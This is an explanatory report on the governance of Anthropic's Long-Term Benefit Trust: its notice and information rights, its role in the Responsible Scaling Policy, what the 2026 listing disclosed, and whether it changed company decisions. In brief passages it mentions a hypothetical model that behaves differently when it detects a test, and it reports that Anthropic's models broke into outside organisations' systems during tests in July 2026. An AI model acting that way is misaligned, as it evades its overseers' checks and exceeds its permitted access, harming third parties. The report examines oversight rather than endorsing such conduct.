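Besides electing directors, the trust is entitled to advance notice of some major corporate actions and can request information from Anthropic. The company also consults it on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules on the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. None of this lets the trustees block an action or a policy change, but they can use what they learn to advise the company and to decide when to replace a director. Most of this information comes from Anthropic.

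### Notice of major corporate actions

The Class T stock carries what Anthropic in 2023 called "protective provisions", which only require the company to notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Morley and colleagues add that the notice must come in advance and covers actions by the board. In venture capital, protective provisions usually give investors with preferred stock a veto, often over a sale of the company or a change to its charter.

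In those accounts, neither Anthropic nor its lawyers listed the actions. A merger or a sale of most of the company's assets would fit the description. Releasing a new model probably would not, because executives may be able to approve a release without a board vote.

The only notice period known from the 2024 charter is five days, for a sale or transfer of at least half of the total voting power. Delaware law requires longer notice, at least 20 days, before a stockholder meeting to vote on a merger, and the company must notify even holders of non-voting stock. The trust should therefore hear about such a merger well before the vote, though the board would normally have approved it by then. The charter's clause helps more with deals that need no stockholder meeting, such as a private sale of shares by large investors.

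If the listing charter kept the five-day clause, the clause now covers very little. Because Founder LLC's share carries 50.1% of the general vote, someone could buy every other voting share without reaching half. The trust would be entitled to notice if Founder LLC sold its share, but perhaps not if founders left the LLC and three people ended up controlling it, because the LLC would still hold the share.

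Even short notice can be useful if the trustees act quickly. Suppose they learn on Monday that the board will vote on Friday on whether to sell Anthropic to a buyer who wants to drop its safeguards. They could ask for the terms and tell the directors their objections. If their own directors still supported the sale, the trustees could replace the three they can freely remove. But three votes cannot defeat a motion on a full board of seven, and the trust has no vote when the sale goes to stockholders.

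### The right to ask for information

A separate agreement with the company gives the trustees what Morley and colleagues call "a broad power" to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Since that purpose is to make sure Anthropic balances profit with its mission, the trustees could plausibly ask for safety test results, board minutes or a meeting with the researchers who tested a model.

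The company may withhold information or resources for certain purposes. One of the two examples the lawyers give is avoiding expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and manifestly exceeds the benefit to the trust. The words "clearly" and "manifestly" make this exception hard for Anthropic to use. If the trustees wanted a test repeated at a cost of $2 million, a company worth more than a trillion dollars would struggle to call that clearly unreasonable. It would have a better case if they wanted 20 engineers to stop work for a week just before a release.

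The other example, protecting confidential customer information, could matter more, because some of the hardest questions about Anthropic's models concern what customers do with them. In a dispute like the one with the Pentagon, the trustees might want to know which military uses the government had asked for. Anthropic could withhold that as confidential customer information, and might have to if it was classified. The lawyers present these two grounds only as examples, so the agreement may contain others.

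The trustees could presumably sue under the agreement if Anthropic refused a request they thought was proper. Because the trust is a stockholder, they may also be able to use Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets stockholders inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. If the company refuses or does not answer within five business days, the stockholder can go to court. Since 2025 the law has mostly limited inspection to formal records, including board minutes and the material directors received before they acted. Those records could show the trustees what the directors knew about a model, but not a test result that never reached the board.

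The trustees might also get information from the directors the trust elects, who see the board's papers. Delaware courts have sometimes allowed an investor to see what its representative on a board sees. But the trust's directors are not clearly its representatives, because they owe their duties to the company and all its stockholders. A director who passed confidential papers to the trustees without the board's agreement would take a legal risk.

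It also matters who those directors are. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, first thought the fourth director it appointed was Chris Liddell, then decided that Daniela Amodei was more likely. Liddell would explain the dates more simply. But if it was Amodei, one of the trust's directors is also the company's president, and could tell the trustees little that management did not already want them to know.

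### Meetings, staff and money

Trustees also give advice. In January 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was joining the trust, it described the trustees' role as choosing directors and "advising the Board and leadership" on how to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. The announcement did not include a schedule of meetings or explain whether the trustees meet the board as a group or speak to directors individually. These details matter because a trustee briefed monthly by the researchers who test the models would know far more than one who sees the chief executive twice a year.

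Morley and colleagues report that the trust's documents also require the trustees to consult Anthropic on certain key matters. Before appointing a new trustee, the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive and consider their views. This duty is therefore part of the original design, although Anthropic did not mention it in its 2023 account. The trustees only have to consider these views, so they can appoint someone whom the chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes.

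Public information offers only small clues about the trust's staff. Richard Fontaine spoke of an "LTBT team" when he joined, which could mean the other trustees or employees who support them. Christopher Stubbs referred a student newspaper's questions to Anthropic, so the trust probably has no press office. Morley and colleagues worked on the arrangement as Anthropic's lawyers, and it is unclear whether the trustees have their own lawyers, whom they would need to enforce the information agreement.

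According to the lawyers, the trustees get resources by asking for them. The lawyers don't mention a fixed budget, though there may be one. A fixed budget would matter in a dispute. With, say, $5 million a year to spend as they liked, the trustees could hire experts to check a test without telling management why. If they have to request the money, Anthropic learns what they are worried about and can argue that the work isn't appropriate to the trust's purpose.

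A listed company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its accounts, has stronger rights than the trustees. Federal securities rules let it hire its own lawyers and advisers, for example to check revenue figures, and the company must pay whatever the committee decides is appropriate. The committee must also set up a confidential, anonymous way for employees to report concerns about accounting. Anthropic has had to follow these rules since its listing. The trustees have to rely on a contract if they want independent help checking whether a model is dangerous.

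### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning those where a model directly causes large-scale devastation. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a forum post that reproduces the company's announcement, gives the example of terrorists or governments using a model to make biological weapons. The policy also covers models that cause destruction by acting on their own.

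Under the 2023 version, the board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic also promised to share the results of its safety tests promptly with the board and the trust.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the rule on changes and made the trust's right to information more precise. The trustees were to receive two new reports before Anthropic went ahead with a release. The Capability Report assesses whether a model has reached a threshold, such as being able to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. The Safeguards Report assesses whether the company's protections are good enough for a model that has reached one. Two revisions in 2025 changed some thresholds and security requirements but not the trust's role.

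Version 3.0 of the policy, a disputed rewrite from February 2026, put broader Risk Reports at its centre. The blogger thesythesis.ai writes in *The Filing* that the trust can request external review of risk reports. That would be a gain for the trust, because it could get a second opinion without relying on management to seek one. But an unsigned blog post is weak evidence for a formal power, and the claim still needs to be confirmed against the policy itself.

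| Subject | 2023 version | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes to the policy | Consulted; the board approves | Consulted; the board approves | Probably the same |
| Risk assessments | Informed of test results | Informed through reports before a release | Probably informed; unconfirmed |
| Reported non-compliance | No known role | No known role; the board gets updates | Unconfirmed |
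| External review | No known role | Informed of outside comments on reports | Reportedly able to request it; unconfirmed |

No confirmed provision in any version of the policy requires the trust's approval. The trustees can object during a consultation, but the directors can still approve the change. The trust's influence over the policy therefore depends on its influence over the board. That influence was weaker in February 2026 than in April, when the trust's appointees became a majority of the board.

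### One report, from draft to trust

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model and its researchers want to know whether the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under version 2.0 of the policy, they run tests, compare the results with the threshold and draft a Capability Report. The policy gives the trustees no role at this stage. They could use the information agreement to ask for the draft, but only if they knew it existed.

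Other employees then comment on the draft, and the company may ask outside experts to do the same. Next, the report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Jared Kaplan took over that post from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Kaplan and the chief executive are both co-founders, so two founders would decide whether the model had reached the threshold and whether to release it.

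If Amodei and Kaplan decided to go ahead, they had to send their decision, the report and any comments to the board and the trust before the release. This was the trustees' best opportunity to act. The trustees could ask why a test had stopped early or request the raw results. They could tell the directors, including the two on the board's safety and risk committee, that they thought the evidence was weak. If the directors ignored them, the trustees could replace some of the directors.

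But the policy set no minimum time between sending the report and releasing the model. Trustees with full-time jobs elsewhere could have received 150 pages on Tuesday for a Thursday release, leaving them two days to read the report, find an expert and agree on what to do. A two-week minimum would have made the same right much more useful.

The board would then also have had to overrule the executives, who had already decided to release the model. That would have required a majority of directors, and today the trust can freely choose only three of the seven.

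Under version 3.0, one Risk Report can cover several models and the company's safeguards as a whole, so it won't necessarily arrive just before a release. That could give the trustees more time to study the company's general approach. But if Anthropic finishes a much more capable model soon after a report, the trustees will need newer information, and they may have to ask for it.

### How employees could reach the trustees

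Employees often learn about problems before the board does. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as TIME reported. He joined Anthropic later that month. Any overseer would want to hear such a complaint before the employee making it left.

Under version 2.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. A complaint about the officer could go to one or more directors. The officer had to update the board regularly on serious cases. None of these steps included the trust, so the trustees would have heard about a complaint only if they asked or if a director or executive chose to tell them.

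California's SB 53 has a similar gap. Since January 2026 it has required large AI developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers. The company must share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Trustees are neither officers nor directors, so the law doesn't entitle them to see the reports. The law also protects employees who report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A trustee doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, so an employee who wrote to Shah might have less protection than one who wrote to a regulator.

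An employee could still contact a trustee informally, since the trustees' names are public. Anthropic could make this safer by naming the trust as a recipient in its reporting policy and promising not to punish anyone who reports to it. This would take almost no money or effort. It would also help employees judge the trust, which they may have to do if their Class E stock lets them vote on the trust's powers.

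### Whether the trustees would know when to act

Anthropic meant the trust for extreme events and expected the board to make the important decisions, with advice from trustees who were experts in fields that mattered to the mission. On this view, the trustees can know less than the directors, as long as they know enough to tell whether the directors are doing their job.

A good legal argument in Anthropic's favor is that the trust can remove most of the company's directors without giving a reason, so the trustees never have to prove that a model is dangerous. If the company refused to show them a test result a week before a release, they could replace a director for supporting the refusal. Executives who understood this would hesitate to refuse.

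That works only for information the trustees know exists. They cannot ask for the results of a test nobody has told them about, and an extreme event may look ordinary at first. For example, a researcher might notice that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and a manager might record this as a minor problem to fix later, so the trustees could miss it even if no executive lied.

OpenAI's board had the same difficulty, although its directors could dismiss the chief executive themselves. Helen Toner, who voted to fire Sam Altman, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that two executives later brought the directors screenshots and documents about Altman's conduct. The directors acted after people inside the company went around Altman, which is why the lack of a known channel from Anthropic's staff to the trustees is a serious weakness.

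Decisions that favour safety are also easier to see than decisions that don't. Anthropic warns investors that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. Management has more reason to tell the trustees when it does this than when it skips a week of testing because a competitor is about to release a model.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* says that the trust exists to act against people with enormous incentives, which is hard, and that its terms could leave it powerless in practice "even if the people who wrote it weren't trying to sabotage it". The exceptions in the information agreement show how this could happen. Protecting customers' secrets is reasonable, but a trustee who cannot see how customers use the models may miss the most important risk.

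The trustees also need to understand what they receive. When the trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, Kingston thought the trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but was weaker on loss of control and on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. As a partial exception, Kingston noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. His endorsement suggests that he takes the danger seriously, but not that he could find the flaw in a 150-page safety report. Stubbs, who joined later, is better prepared to look for one.

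The trustees can probably recognise an open conflict, such as a refused request or a resignation in protest, and their power to remove directors suits that kind of case. They are much less likely to notice a gradual decline in the quality of safety work, because they would learn about that work mainly from reports by the people responsible for it.

Outside testers could reduce that dependence. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will go ahead with "embedded evaluators", independent testers who work inside the company, even if its rivals do not. If these evaluators sent their findings to the trustees and management at the same time, the trustees would have information that Anthropic's executives had not edited. The trustees could already ask for this under the agreement that lets them request information and resources.

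## What has been made public about the trust

Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for more than three years, then filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026, 24 days before its shares began trading. Outsiders can now read the rules the trustees operate under, but still can't see their minutes, votes or written advice. Securities law will require Anthropic to report much more about its directors and charter than before, but very little about the trust.

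### From the first announcement to the leaks of 2026

At first, everything known about the trust came from Anthropic or from people who had worked on it. Anthropic's September 2023 announcement explained why the company wanted a trust and named the first trustees. A month later, Morley and colleagues described how many directors the trust would elect at each stage, what it could ask the company for and who could sue the trustees. Neither account said how large a stockholder vote could override the trust, so readers could not check that such a vote would be hard to win.

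In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman listed three public sources on the trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* and objected that none showed that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic announced Jay Kreps's appointment to the board soon afterwards. In an update, Stein-Perlman welcomed the appointment but was about 75% confident that Anthropic had announced it then to save face and pre-empt bad publicity from his post. The timing is weak evidence of a motive. But he was right to ask whether the appointment had come on schedule, since the trust had left its seat unfilled for months and Anthropic did not explain the delay in its announcement.

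AI Lab Watch was then able to buy Anthropic's full charter, which the company had only summarised, because Delaware keeps every corporation's charter on file and sells copies to anyone. The state does not hold bylaws or private contracts, so nobody could get the trust agreement this way. Anthropic's bylaws and its stockholders' voting agreement were circulating online by late 2025, but it is unclear who released them.

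| Date | Document | Released by | Main question it answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Announcement of the trust | Anthropic | Why the trust exists and who the first trustees were |
| October 2023 | Article on the trust's design | Its outside lawyers | How many seats it would fill at each stage |
| May 2024 onwards | Notices of new directors and trustees | Anthropic | Who had joined |
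| June 2024 | Charter | AI Lab Watch, from Delaware's files | How large a vote could override the trust |
| By late 2025 | Bylaws and voting agreement | Unclear | How the company ran votes and who counted as a founder |
| September 2026 | Details of the draft prospectus | The Information, then Reuters | How the founders would keep control |
| 26 October 2026 | Prospectus and exhibits | Anthropic | Which rules would apply after the listing |
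| November 2026 | Amended prospectus | Anthropic | How many shares the founders owned |

Anthropic publishes the appointment notices on its own website, even when the first line credits the trust with the announcement, as in the notice about Richard Fontaine. The notices cover arrivals better than departures, which Anthropic has often announced only alongside a new appointment. The departure dates for Jason Matheny, Paul Christiano and Kreps come from secondhand reports.

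### Drafts, amendments and exhibits

On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. The two-paragraph announcement didn't mention the trust. Confidential review lets the SEC's staff question a company about its draft before the public sees it. Anthropic submitted five confidential amendments before it filed publicly, according to the National Law Review.

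The founders' special share was added to the plan during those months, and the public learned of it from leaks. In late September, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report based on a copy of the draft, and noted that The Information had already published some details. Anthropic declined to comment.

On 22 October, Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article reported that Anthropic executives had recently met public-market investors and promoted the company's revenue and technology, while the provisions governing the trust remained undisclosed. That was accurate, and Anthropic filed four days later. The article's claim that the trust can block important decisions is harder to support, because Anthropic and its lawyers had described only a right to receive notice of such decisions.

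A company that uses confidential review must publicly file every nonpublic draft at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings at which it sells the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anyone can then compare the drafts to see when a governance term appeared. The National Law Review uses such comparisons to look for changes that the SEC may have prompted, but cautions that some reflect new business developments or management's own choices. The SEC's letters to the company, and the replies, would be better evidence of the SEC's influence, and may show whether its staff asked about the trust. The SEC normally releases these letters and replies no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026.

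The trust agreement and the Founder LLC agreement are both public as exhibits to Anthropic's IPO filing, which resolves the question critics had been asking since 2023. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counts 33 exhibits, including five charter and bylaw documents, and lists "the trust and founder agreements" as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, but the redactions Rijo cites concern matters such as chip prices and revenue targets, not the trust.

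Under SEC rules, exhibit number 99 is for additional exhibits a company may wish to file. Anthropic may have published the two agreements by choice, or because SEC staff wanted investors to have them.

The trust agreement (Exhibit 99.1) should settle several points that people had to infer from the charter and the lawyers' article, including whether anyone can remove a trustee mid-term, how many trustees must agree on a director, and how much stock an investor needs to sue the trustees. It may also show whether the trustees must give up their Class T stock after a successful override. These inferences still need to be checked against the exhibit, which may not settle all of them. A company preparing to list usually files the agreement that will apply after listing, so the 2023 terms could still be missing.

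Stein-Perlman had worried that stockholders could overrule the trust, and the prospectus now provides evidence about this. Mowshowitz reads it as supporting the worry, but he identifies the founders and employees, rather than Amazon and Google, as the stockholders who could do so.

Rijo's list doesn't separately name the contract that lets trustees request information from Anthropic. The contract may be part of Exhibit 99.1. If it isn't, outsiders still can't see all the grounds on which the company may refuse a request, and have only the two examples that Morley and colleagues gave in 2023.

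Other exhibits show that employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor, so a safety researcher who left for OpenAI would also lose any vote that the stock carries on the trust's future. The exhibits also show that two charities have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their Anthropic shares.

Some of the ownership figures were disclosed last. The National Law Review found that the amendment of 2 November still lacked certain ownership information, the price range and the number of shares on offer. Without those figures, a reader could know the voting rules but not who could win a vote.

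### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Anthropic's 2023 announcement was still on its website on 22 November 2026, with no note of any edit. Its opening matches the one in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a copy of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. This is some evidence against silent edits, though later parts could still have changed.

The 2023 announcement is still online unchanged, and it describes the trust's majority as being in the future. In July 2026, three months after the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* said that the trust's authority would expand until it controlled a majority. The wording is close enough to the announcement's to suggest that the mistake came from there. A dated note at the top of the page would have prevented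 it while leaving the original text intact.

The differences between the 2023 announcement and the 2026 filing matter more. On its prospectus cover, Anthropic described the trust more cautiously than before.

| Subject | 2023 announcement | 2026 listing documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | The trust "is an independent body" of five | It "is intended to operate as an independent body"; the cover gives no number |
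| Majority of the board | The trust will elect one within four years | The trust "generally" elects one |
| Investors' own director | A seat to represent investors "into the future" | The cover mentions no such seat |
| Override | Very large majorities of stockholders | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

Careful lawyers probably wrote the new wording on independence. Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, and the trust has had empty seats for most of its existence, so a promise of five trustees would have been risky. The treatment of the investors' seat is also unsurprising, since investors in private companies usually give up such rights when the company lists.

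The change to the majority is more substantial. Anthropic attached no condition to its 2023 promise, and it met the deadline with more than a year to spare. The trust still elects four of the seven directors, but Head Topics reports that it needs the committee's consent for one of them, the seventh director. Someone who read the announcement in 2023 would have expected the trust to choose all four freely.

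### What a listed company has to report

When Anthropic was private, it could decide whether and when to announce a new director. It now has to file a Form 8-K, the SEC's report for important events, within four business days of a director joining or leaving. The same deadline applies to a change in control, and to charter or bylaw amendments that Anthropic hasn't already described to stockholders in the materials for a meeting.

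Companies must also disclose on the form any arrangement under which another person selected a new director. When Chris Liddell joined the board in February 2026, Anthropic didn't reveal whether the trust had elected him. It could hardly withhold that information today. A similar rule covers prospectuses, so Anthropic's prospectus should show who elected each director serving at the time.

The rules require less disclosure about departures. If the trustees removed a director without giving a reason, Anthropic would have to report the removal and its date but not the trustees' motive. If a director resigned over a disagreement with the company that its executives knew about, Anthropic would have to describe the dispute and file any letter the director wrote about it. A director who thought Anthropic was releasing a dangerous model could therefore put the objection on the public record by resigning.

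Anthropic must also send stockholders a proxy statement before each annual meeting. It covers the directors' backgrounds, pay and independence, and their significant dealings with the company. It also lists anyone who holds more than 5% of a class of voting stock, which should include the trust because it holds all of the Class T stock.

Trustees are neither directors nor officers, so the rules on directors don't apply to them. If a trustee resigned in protest, Anthropic might not have to report it. Nasdaq requires listed companies to announce news likely to affect the share price. That might cover all the trustees resigning at once, but probably not a single resignation.

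The public also might not learn promptly of changes to the trust agreement. If the trustees and the company agreed to lengthen trustees' terms from one year to three, for example, they might not need to amend the charter. Anthropic would have to report the change promptly if the agreement counted as one of its own material contracts, or if the change materially altered the rights of Class A stockholders. A longer term might meet neither condition, and the public could be left with an outdated exhibit.

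No rule requires Anthropic or the trustees to publish:

- minutes of the trust's meetings, or how each trustee voted
- the names of people the trustees considered for the board and turned down
- the company's comments on possible trustees
- advice to the board and executives, including the trustees' views on changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy
- notices of major corporate actions that the trust receives, unless the action itself has to be public
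- requests for information that the company refused

### Whether the trustees should publish their advice

CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes the trust as advising Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks and effects on society. There are good reasons to give that advice in private. Executives are more likely to bring trustees an embarrassing test result if they don't expect to read about it in the news. They can also back down more easily if nobody outside knows there was an argument. Companies normally keep their board minutes private for much the same reasons.

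The listing strengthens the case for secrecy. If a trustee announced that a new model looked unsafe, the share price could fall within minutes, and anyone who heard the news earlier could have traded on it. The trustees may also learn about customers' plans, or about weaknesses that an attacker could use before Anthropic fixed them.

The trust has no beneficiaries who could demand an account of what the trustees do. Anthropic presents the trust as a check on its own conduct, but outsiders have little besides the appointments to judge it by. In 2023 the company called the trust an experiment and wrote, "we are empiricists and want to see how it works." Other companies cannot learn much from the experiment if Anthropic keeps the results private. Employees would have a more immediate use for the information if their Class E stock lets them vote on the trust's powers.

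Former employees have not always been free to fill gaps in the public record. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum that calls Anthropic's governance opaque, reports that the company put concealed non-disparagement and non-disclosure clauses in severance agreements. The post says Anthropic backed off only after people criticised OpenAI for a similar practice.

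In 2024 Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or to let an outsider he trusted read it under a confidentiality agreement and report any serious concerns. He also wanted Anthropic to commit to promptly announcing major changes to the trust. On AI Lab Watch he called these requests low priority and complained mainly that Anthropic bragged about the trust without justifying it. Anthropic has since met the first request. The SEC's rules partly meet the second, for changes made through the charter.

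Publishing a trust agreement has precedent. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, has its own on its website, with sections on the trust's purpose, its amendment and the use of independent judgement. Anthropic's agreement is one of 33 exhibits in a regulator's database. The company could easily post a copy beside its 2023 announcement.

The Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates, which Ben Bernanke used to chair, publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting and full transcripts about five years later. Its members can argue in private, but they know that people will eventually read what they said. A workable compromise would be for Anthropic's trustees to publish their advice after a similar delay, leaving out customers' secrets and security weaknesses.

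They could publish some facts much sooner. An annual report could give the number of meetings, notices received, and requests for information that Anthropic refused. It could also state whether the company consulted the trustees before each change to the Responsible Scaling Policy. None of this would expose a customer or reveal the content of anyone's advice, so the case for confidentiality barely applies.

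## Whether the trust has changed decisions

The trustees don't publish their votes or their advice, so outsiders have to judge the trust's influence mostly from what Anthropic does. The trust has clearly changed who sits on the board, but it is much harder to show that it has changed anything the company did. The trustees probably agreed to a listing charter that weakened their own position, though this is an inference.

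### Four grades of evidence

Evidence of the trust's influence comes in four grades, listed here from strongest to weakest:

- a recorded formal act, such as an announcement that the trust has elected a director
- a recorded consultation, such as minutes in which trustees comment on a draft policy
- influence asserted by an interested party, such as a trustee or executive who calls the trust important
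- silence, meaning that someone has searched the filings, announcements and interviews where the trust would probably appear and found nothing

A recorded consultation proves that the trustees had a chance to influence a decision, but it doesn't prove that they did. A rule requiring consultation proves less, because the company may have ignored it or treated it as a formality. If nobody has properly searched for evidence in a case, the lack of it doesn't show that the trust played no part. The trust's part in three of the cases below is unknown, and court filings or interviews may yet reveal it.

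Even real silence about the trust is hard to interpret, because different events can leave the same public record. Suppose Anthropic delays a model by a month and nobody mentions the trust. The trustees may have done nothing, or they may have privately persuaded the chief executive, who then announced the delay as his own idea. The executives may also have chosen to wait because they expected the trustees to object and didn't want to lose a sympathetic director.

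Silence can be weak evidence about whether the trust has changed decisions, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the trust is equally likely to be any of four kinds, each with the probability of a year of silence given below.

| Kind of trust | Chance before | Chance that it produces silence | Chance after a silent year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idle | 25% | 95% | 35% |
| Deters without acting | 25% | 90% | 33% |
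| Advises in private | 25% | 80% | 29% |
| Fights in public | 25% | 10% | 4% |

A year of public silence almost rules out a trust that fights in public, but it says little about which of the other three possibilities is true. Private records could distinguish them. If a draft policy changed after the trustees read it, that would suggest they gave useful advice, and an executive's email about how the trustees might react would suggest deterrence. For outsiders, the best substitute is to check whether Anthropic's behavior changed as the trust's power grew.

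Anthropic built the trust for what it called in 2023 "key junctures", when its decisions would affect people far beyond the company. Five of the six cases below are such junctures. The sixth is the election of directors, through which the trust was supposed to influence the other five.

| Case | What the trust could do | Evidence of what it did | Would the outcome plausibly have differed without it? |
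| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election of directors, 2024 to 2026 | Decide alone | Recorded formal acts | Yes, for who sat on the board |
| Policy revision, February 2026 | Comment before the board voted | Unknown | Probably not |
| Pentagon dispute, from February 2026 | Advise | Unknown | Probably not |
| Release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Advise, and perhaps rely on a board majority | Silence, in a thin record | Probably not |
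| Response to test intrusions, July 2026 | Advise and request information | Unknown | Possibly, in the details |
| Founders' 50.1% of the vote, 2026 | Probably refuse part of the change | Consent inferred, not confirmed | Yes, if the trustees could refuse |

### The election of directors

Before the listing, the trust filled four of the seven board seats, common stockholders filled two and holders of voting preferred stock filled one, according to loops, who described Anthropic's amended charter from September 2026. This suggests that the trust chose Chris Liddell as well as Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan. Counting Liddell's inferred appointment, the trust has taken four formal acts.

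Without the trust, stockholders would have filled those seats. They probably wouldn't have chosen exactly the same people, but they might well have chosen similar ones. All four directors would fit on the board of an ordinary large company, and management publicly welcomed them. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic quoted Daniela Amodei as saying that he "brings something rare to our board". Trustees can reasonably choose someone management likes, but a director management would not have chosen would be better evidence of independence, and none of the four is an obvious example. Outsiders also don't know how any of them voted.

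The trust's failure to act may have mattered as much as its appointments. Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, and his seat was apparently still empty when the company listed 181 days later. If Liddell held a trust seat, the trust's appointees could outvote the other directors for only 38 days, from Narasimhan's arrival on 14 April until Kreps left. Leaving the seat empty split the board three to three, and the September charter still let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break most ties.

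loops thought the trustees should "really get on" with filling it. They may have had a good reason to wait, since some candidates would rather join a board after a listing than during one. But the trustees knew about the tie-break, or should have, and they could at least have appointed someone temporarily.

### The policy revision of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the previous version, the board had to consult the trust before approving any change, so the three trustees then serving (Neil "Buddy" Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar) should have had a chance to comment. Cuéllar had joined only weeks earlier. What they said, and whether Anthropic changed the draft in response, is unknown.

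If the trustees objected to the revision, the directors they had chosen could not have stopped it if the other three supported it. The trust had chosen at most three of the six directors by the end of that month, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Such a conflict seems unlikely for a safety policy.

When Anthropic reconsidered one of its most important promises, the trustees could only advise, because they had delayed using their right to appoint a majority of the board. If they had used it, their directors could have voted the revision down.

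A board with a trust majority might have approved the revision anyway. A company that pauses alone can lose customers and staff to less careful competitors, and experienced executives would take that argument seriously. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as still relying on the same argument.

This case also counts against the idea that the trust works mainly by deterrence. Anthropic dropped the pledge 15 months after the trust gained the right to appoint a majority of the board. If executives were avoiding decisions that the trustees might punish, they should have avoided dropping a safety commitment. Either they expected the trustees to accept it, or they weren't worried about what the trustees would do. But if the trustees supported the revision after studying it, the case is weak evidence of how they would respond to a decision they opposed.

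### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted to limit what the American military could do with its models. In February 2026, President Trump said he was directing the government to stop working with the company, and the Pentagon said it would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO*. In March, Anthropic sued to keep the Pentagon from putting it on a national security blacklist.

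The trust has no vote on contracts or lawsuits, but two of its three members had unusually relevant experience. Fontaine runs a defence policy institute and had advised the Pentagon, and Cuéllar had been a judge. Someone at Anthropic very probably asked for their views. In August, the company hired Cuéllar to manage its relations with governments. This may mean that its leaders had found his advice useful during the dispute, but they could also have hired him because of his CV.

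The trustees probably weren't needed to produce this result, whatever they advised. Anthropic's leaders kept their limits and accepted the loss of government business, which is the direction mission-minded trustees would have pushed them. The trust might have mattered more if the leaders had wanted to give in. Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar could then have told the directors that the company was abandoning its purpose, though they could not have forced it to hold out.

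The trust may also have helped by making Anthropic's directors harder to replace, since investors who wanted a quick settlement could not vote out the directors it had elected. But those directors were not a majority at the time, and the founders had no obvious wish to settle, so this protection was probably not decisive. The lawsuit is the best place to look for more evidence, because executives sometimes explain in sworn statements how a company reached its position.

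### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

According to CNA, Mythos debuted in April 2026 as Anthropic's most advanced model at the time and was designed for defensive cybersecurity tasks. Such a model can help attackers as well as defenders find weaknesses in software. Anthropic restricted access to the preview version.

The trustees probably knew about the model before its release, because earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy had required Anthropic to send them its risk assessments, and the company probably kept that practice. They may also have been entitled to formal notice because, according to loops, the September 2026 charter requires Anthropic to notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. An ordinary release may not count as a transfer, since customers send questions to a model that stays on Anthropic's servers. Giving another company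 a copy of the model would more clearly count as one.

CNA's timeline never mentions the trust, so its failure to connect the trust with the release is very weak evidence. The timing is also little help, because the trust's appointees became a majority on 14 April and CNA gives only the month of the release. Of the five company decisions, the release is the only one that might have fallen within the 38 days when the appointees could outvote the rest of the board.

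Anthropic's directors may never have voted on a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such decisions. If executives can decide releases themselves, the board can intervene only if a majority of directors objects.

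Even without the trust, the executives had plenty of reasons to restrict Mythos. An attack that used the model could have led to lawsuits and new regulation, and would have embarrassed a company that advertises its caution. The decision shows that Anthropic sometimes gives up sales for safety, but a company with the same founders and no trust would plausibly have made the same decision.

### The response to the test intrusions

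In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. The company had to decide how to investigate, what to tell the public, and which tests to stop or redesign. The trustees' part in those decisions is unknown.

The trustees could have helped by using their information agreement to ask for the test logs, or by asking Anthropic to pay for an outside investigation. They didn't need deep technical knowledge to see that something had gone wrong. Advice can change details such as how long a pause lasts or how much a company publishes.

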